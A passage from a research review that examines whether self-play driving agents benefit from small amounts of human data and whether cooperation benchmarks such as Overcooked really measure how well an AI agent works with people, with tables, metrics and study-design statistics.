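The agent also moved more like a human driver. On average, pure self-play agents were 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the route, and 30 minutes of human data reduced this to 5.6 metres. The score on a later version of the realism test used for GIGAFLOW rose from 0.68 to 0.725. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, but completed far fewer scenes, so a high realism score does not necessarily mean that an agent drives well in human traffic.

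### Is 30 minutes really enough?

The 30 minutes covers only the driving the clone learned from. Self-play also took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which come from 125 hours of real traffic. With the same 30 minutes of driving data, the at-fault rate was 14% when self-play used ten scenes and 0.7% when it used 50,000. Maps and starting positions are cheaper to collect than good examples of driving, but they are still information about human traffic.

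Other researchers disagree about whether to use a human guide at all. *SPACeR* (2025) goes further than Cornelisse and colleagues by keeping self-play close to a large model trained on human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation penalties tie an agent to recorded behaviour and stop it from exploring freely. Cornelisse and colleagues' agents became far better drivers than their clones, so these penalties need not tie an agent closely to recorded behaviour. Still, the agents' realism score stopped improving after 30 minutes of data, and the researchers suspect that the quality of the clone limited it.

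Human examples from one city may also help in another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that self-play made driving in new cities more successful and more realistic without human examples from those cities.

### Cars that react

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the agents in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, using two kinds of traffic. One kind replayed the recordings, and the other followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives percentages.

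| Training | At-fault, replayed cars | At-fault, reactive cars | Clean completions, replayed cars | Clean completions, reactive cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | 4.9 | 3.8 | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| With 30 minutes of data | 2.6 | 2.8 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| With 3 hours | 2.8 | 3.6 | 93.5 | 89.0 |
| With 30 hours | 2.1 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 90.8 |
| SMART, 52 days | 2.7 | not tested | 43.3 | not tested |

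With replayed cars, 30 minutes of human data nearly halved the at-fault rate of pure self-play. With reactive cars, the reduction was smaller and could be due to chance, and three hours of data made almost no difference. Clean completions didn't improve with either amount. The method and SMART had almost equal at-fault rates with replayed cars, although the researchers write that their method kept its margin over SMART in these harder scenes.

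Human data may still be useful among people, despite the smaller benefit. Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model react but lack some of the habits that the clone learned, while replayed cars have human habits but don't react. A live driver has human habits and reacts, and can also be surprised, hesitate or change their mind because of what the agent does.

When the researchers trained agents directly in replayed traffic, the at-fault collision rate there fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%, better than any result with the clone. But the same agents had more collisions when they drove among their own copies. Their low collision rate with recordings may therefore partly reflect practice with cars that never respond to them.

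Simulated tests may also require little coordination. *DriveZero* (2026) compared an agent trained alongside up to ten copies of itself with one that controlled only its own car. Training with copies gave no consistent advantage in six simulated tests, even though the agent trained that way received twice as many updates.

### The missing test with live drivers

None of these studies tested a self-play driver with live people. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question how far their results carry over to real roads, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. Sisask and colleagues plan to use their agents on a real car in Tartu but have not yet done so.

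Researchers could start with people driving in a simulator. Bi and Wang (2026) built *CommonRoad-Game* because many existing platforms rely on recorded data or don't let people take part in real time. It lets people drive in the same simulated traffic as a planning program and records what happens. Testing agents trained with no human data, 30 minutes of it and three hours of it in such traffic would show whether people find the agents trained with human data easier to drive with, and whether people have fewer collisions around them.

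## Do high scores show that an agent is cooperating with a person?

A high team score shows cooperation only if neither player could have earned it alone. In many Overcooked kitchens, each cook can make soup without help, so a person can make up for an agent that contributes little. Scores with artificial partners are also doubtful evidence of cooperation with people, because agents sometimes rank differently when they play with people.

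### How a person can make up for the agent

In Counter Circuit, the kitchen with a long counter in the middle, passing onions over the counter saves walking but fails if the other cook ignores them.

Suppose a person playing a game alone would deliver four soups and score 80 points (the numbers are invented). With an agent as a partner, the team would still score 80 if the agent stood in a corner, or if it delivered two soups but blocked the way so often that the person delivered only two. The agent adds nothing in either case, but a reader can't tell this from the score.

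In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) explain how training can produce such agents. Cooks who work separately already score well, while passing onions is worthwhile only if both cooks do their part. An agent that learns by trial and error may therefore rarely try passing them.

### Counting useful exchanges

Biswas and colleagues measure cooperation by counting the times one player's action makes the other's possible. They describe each action by the facts that must be true beforehand (its preconditions) and the facts it makes true (its effects). Two actions by different players form an interdependence if

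effects of the first action ⊆ preconditions of the second action

Their main example is an onion that changes hands in Counter Circuit:

1. A person puts an onion on the counter, which makes "onion on counter" true. This is an opening, because the agent could now act on it.
2. The agent picks up the onion. It could do so only because "onion on counter" was true, so the two actions form an interdependence.
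3. The onion ends up in a soup, so the exchange has advanced the goal.
4. The person never gets the onion back in the same state, and the agent had not held it before, so the onion has not gone round in a loop.

An exchange that meets all these conditions is constructive. If the agent put the onion back on the counter and the person picked it up again, the exchange would be non-constructive.

### How often agents took up people's openings

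The researchers recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. They tested COLE, MEP, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and HSP. Some of HSP's practice partners have their own preferences, such as fetching plates. The table compares Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, with Forced Coordination, where it is required.

| Agent | Score, optional | Constructive exchanges | Openings taken up | Score, required | Constructive exchanges | Openings taken up |
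|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 30% | 57 | 11.4 | 62% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 18% | 44 | 8.7 | 60% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 19% | 61 | 12.1 | 59% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 2% | 35 | 7.1 | 63% |

When cooperation was optional, the agents ignored most of the opportunities people gave them to cooperate, and their scores correlated only weakly with constructive exchanges (r = 0.19). The correlation was strong when cooperation was required (r = 0.81).

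The strong correlation reflects the kitchen more than the agents. Assuming the usual 20 points per soup, all four agents averaged almost exactly four exchanges per soup in Forced Coordination, which is the number required because three onions and a plate have to cross the counter for every soup. In Counter Circuit, every agent averaged less than one exchange per soup. FCP had the most exchanges per soup there but the lowest score, so a higher rate of exchange does not necessarily make an agent a better partner.

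Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted partner in Counter Circuit that only put onions on the counter. HSP and FCP took none of the onions and scored zero, although they had scored 120 and 60 there with copies of themselves. They could have fetched their own onions, so the zero scores suggest that they had stopped functioning. Onions left on the counter may have been as unfamiliar to them as the plates that confused agents in Gessler and colleagues' informal trial. HSP and FCP did better with people, probably because people cooked when the agent didn't.

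The percentages should be read with some caution. A person may put an onion down just to free their hands, so not every opening was an invitation. The study also didn't test pairs of people, so it doesn't show how many openings a human partner would have taken up.

Some cooperation, such as stepping aside in a narrow passage, involves no exchange. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured part of this by counting collisions between the person and the agent per soup delivered. Collision and exchange counts complement each other, because an agent that stays out of the way may have few of both.

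In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive exchanges to the training reward of FCP, MEP and HSP. The agents learned to make more exchanges, and their scores stayed about the same. The researchers did not test them with people, so it is unclear whether the agents would respond better to a person's openings.

### Which stand-ins predict results with people?

Kitchens that require cooperation make scores easier to interpret, but they may not separate good agents from bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that most methods, including ordinary self-play, did similarly well in the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens. The methods differed more in kitchens the researchers added, which had more passing back and forth, a corridor wide enough for only one cook, or several recipes.

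Their toolkit, ZSC-Eval, also provides a new kind of test partner, trained on the ordinary game reward plus a few random bonuses and penalties. For instance, a cook that loses 20 points for every plate it picks up learns to leave the plates to someone else. The researchers train a best response alongside each partner, then choose a set of partners that call for different responses.

To do this, they describe the best response to each partner by a list of numbers, θ, that records how often it does things such as delivering soup. They then choose partners that make the determinant of the matrix K large, where K_ij = θ_i · θ_j. For two lists scaled to length 1, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is their dot product. This is 0 if the two best responses behave identically and 1 if they have nothing in common. Two partners with different habits therefore add little variety if the same response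 suits both.

To check the toolkit against play with people, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 participants and obtained valid data from 145. Each person played with seven agents in two kitchens, in random order. The published ranking compares five methods (HSP, MEP, FCP, COLE and ordinary self-play). The table shows how closely the methods' ranking by score with each kind of test partner matched their ranking with people, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Self-play came last with every kind of partner, which makes all the rankings look more alike, so the last two columns give the figures without it.

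| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Ring, without self-play | Circuit, without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

ZSC-Eval's partners were the best overall guide to results with people, though they only tied with the human proxy in Coordination Ring. Self-play agents were the worst guide. In Counter Circuit, testing with them ranked the method that did best with people last among the other four. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because self-play agents trained from different seeds behave much alike, so they resemble the partners that many methods train with.

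This is encouraging evidence for ZSC-Eval, but there isn't much of it. Four methods can come in only 24 orders, so even a random ranking would match perfectly one time in 24. (The Hanabi proxies built by Dizdarević and colleagues have had no such check.)

### Human rankings can disagree too

Two of the studies tested the same four methods with people in Counter Circuit and got almost opposite results:

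| Rank by score with people | Wang and colleagues | Biswas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HSP | COLE |
| 2 | FCP | MEP |
| 3 | MEP | HSP |
| 4 | COLE | FCP |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.8. In the study by COLE's designers, students preferred it to FCP and MEP. Wang and colleagues tested far more people, but they simplified part of COLE's training to save time, which may have weakened it. Agents trained with the same named method can therefore play at different levels, and no stand-in can predict a human ranking that changes between studies.

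Kang and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by testing the same seven methods with other agents, with human proxies and with 40 people. Their own method, SBC, trains an agent with partners that have learned to avoid randomly chosen situations, for example by taking a different route. SBC came first with people in all five standard kitchens. It also came first with the proxies in all five, and in cross-play in the four kitchens covered by the main comparison, so in this study either test would have correctly identified the best method for playing with people.

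They may be less reliable for ranking the other methods. Here are three of the cross-play averages:

| Kitchen | FCP | CEC | E3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 98 |
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 38 |

E3T was the weakest of the three in both kitchens. But when Jha and colleagues tested the methods with 80 people in the same two kitchens, E3T scored highest and FCP lowest. This is a reason not to choose a partner for people from cross-play scores alone, although it is not a clean test of cross-play because the two research groups trained their agents separately.

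### A planned test of cross-play rankings

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) notes that researchers rarely check directly whether cross-play rankings hold with people. It presents a design for a study that would check this, using a game in which two players land a spacecraft. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

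The study compared four ways to train the agent that controls the main engine. Its own method uses practice partners with human-like delays and limited perception. These partners take roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds to respond to a change and can't detect very small changes in speed or tilt. The other methods are FCP, population-based training, and training the two players together from scratch.

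In cross-play, agents trained with human-like partners averaged 250.8 points, compared with 251.7 for population-based training, 244.4 for FCP and 227.7 for joint training. Each average covers ten separately trained agents, which played with partners produced by all four methods.

The planned study will have 100 participants. Each will play 20 short games alone, 20 with each type of agent in random order, then another 20 alone. The study will use ten trained agents for each method, and ten people will play with each agent. Participants will also rank the agents and say whether they prefer to play alone.

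As of October 2026, the study had not taken place. When it does, it may reveal little about the order of the top three methods, because they are only about 7 points apart in cross-play. It will more clearly test whether joint training also comes last with people.

### Tasks that don't need memory

A high score is also weak evidence of social reasoning if a much simpler strategy can earn it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 cooperative tasks that researchers commonly use to test agents. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory. An agent without memory chooses each action only from what it observes at that moment.

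Memory significantly improved scores in only 16 of the 37 tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks where memory helped |
|---|---|
| Particle games, including Spread | 3 of 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles | 12 of 12 |
| Robots with several controllers | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 |

Agents with no memory can't work out a partner's habits from earlier in the game, yet they did as well as any others in Overcooked. A high self-play score there is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned to understand its partner. This holds even in OvercookedV2, probably because a training partner's signals become a fixed code, as Alice's do in the signalling game.

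Memory may still help with strangers, because the audit tested agents only with their training partners, whose habits they had already learned. In the study by Mon-Williams and colleagues, memory helped in Overcooked when partners varied in speed and the agent could choose their jobs. Tessera and colleagues also say that their agents failed to make good use of memory in Hanabi, so memory may still be needed to play that game well.

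Reactive agents can still respond to other players, for example by walking around someone in the way. And in the tasks where memory helped, agents may have used it to track their surroundings rather than their teammates. The researchers therefore also measured whether one player's observations and history helped to predict another's actions, beyond what could be predicted from that other player's own history. This information helped in one of the five original Overcooked kitchens and nine of the 11 in OvercookedV2, which suggests that the redesigned kitchens are a better place to look for reasoning about a partner. The threshold was low, though, because a task passed if any agent, under any of the training set-ups, scored above the average for shuffled data.

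### What a sound human test reports

A report should give the team's score, the agent's contribution and the person's contribution separately for each type of agent. The five-person test of attention-based agents did not separate the people's scores in this way. When players share a score, researchers can count the onions, plates and soups each one handled, along with constructive exchanges and collisions. A very fast agent can raise the score by doing most of the work. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a test that prevented this by limiting agents to the input speed of an average player.

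People's ratings of agents can differ from the agents' scores. For example, people rated CEC above E3T, even though E3T scored higher. Wang and colleagues found that ratings and scores generally agreed, but they had told participants to rank the agents by performance and offered a bonus for high scores, which probably increased the agreement. Studies also ask different questions, so their ratings are hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) develops and validates standard rating scales that could help.

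*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes asking whether a team achieves something that neither the person nor the AI could achieve alone. This requires a solo score for each. In a pilot for the spacecraft study, people controlling the whole craft averaged 77 points, while agents without human-like limits averaged 286. If a person and an agent scored 200 together, the agent would have helped the person but would have done better alone.

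**Several training seeds.** One training run can produce an unusually good or bad agent. When Wolski and colleagues trained eight agents with one variant of their method, three turned out noticeably weaker than the rest. If each method has K trained agents and N people play with them, the standard error of its average score is roughly

√( σ_run² / K + σ_play² / N )

where σ_run is the spread between training runs and σ_play is the remaining variation between people's results. With invented values of 15 and 40 points, one agent and 100 people give an error of 15.5. Recruiting 1,000 people reduces it only to 15.1, while using ten agents with the original 100 people reduces it to 6.2. Zhang and colleagues drew on eight trained agents per method in their test of CECP, and Kang and colleagues used five.

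**Enough participants.** If everyone plays with both of two agents, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = 7.85 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation, across people, of the difference between their two scores. If s is 40 points, detecting a 20-point difference takes about 32 people and a 10-point difference about 126. Having each person play several games with each agent makes s smaller, so fewer people are needed. But people learn an agent's habits as they play, and only their first game with it tests zero-shot coordination.
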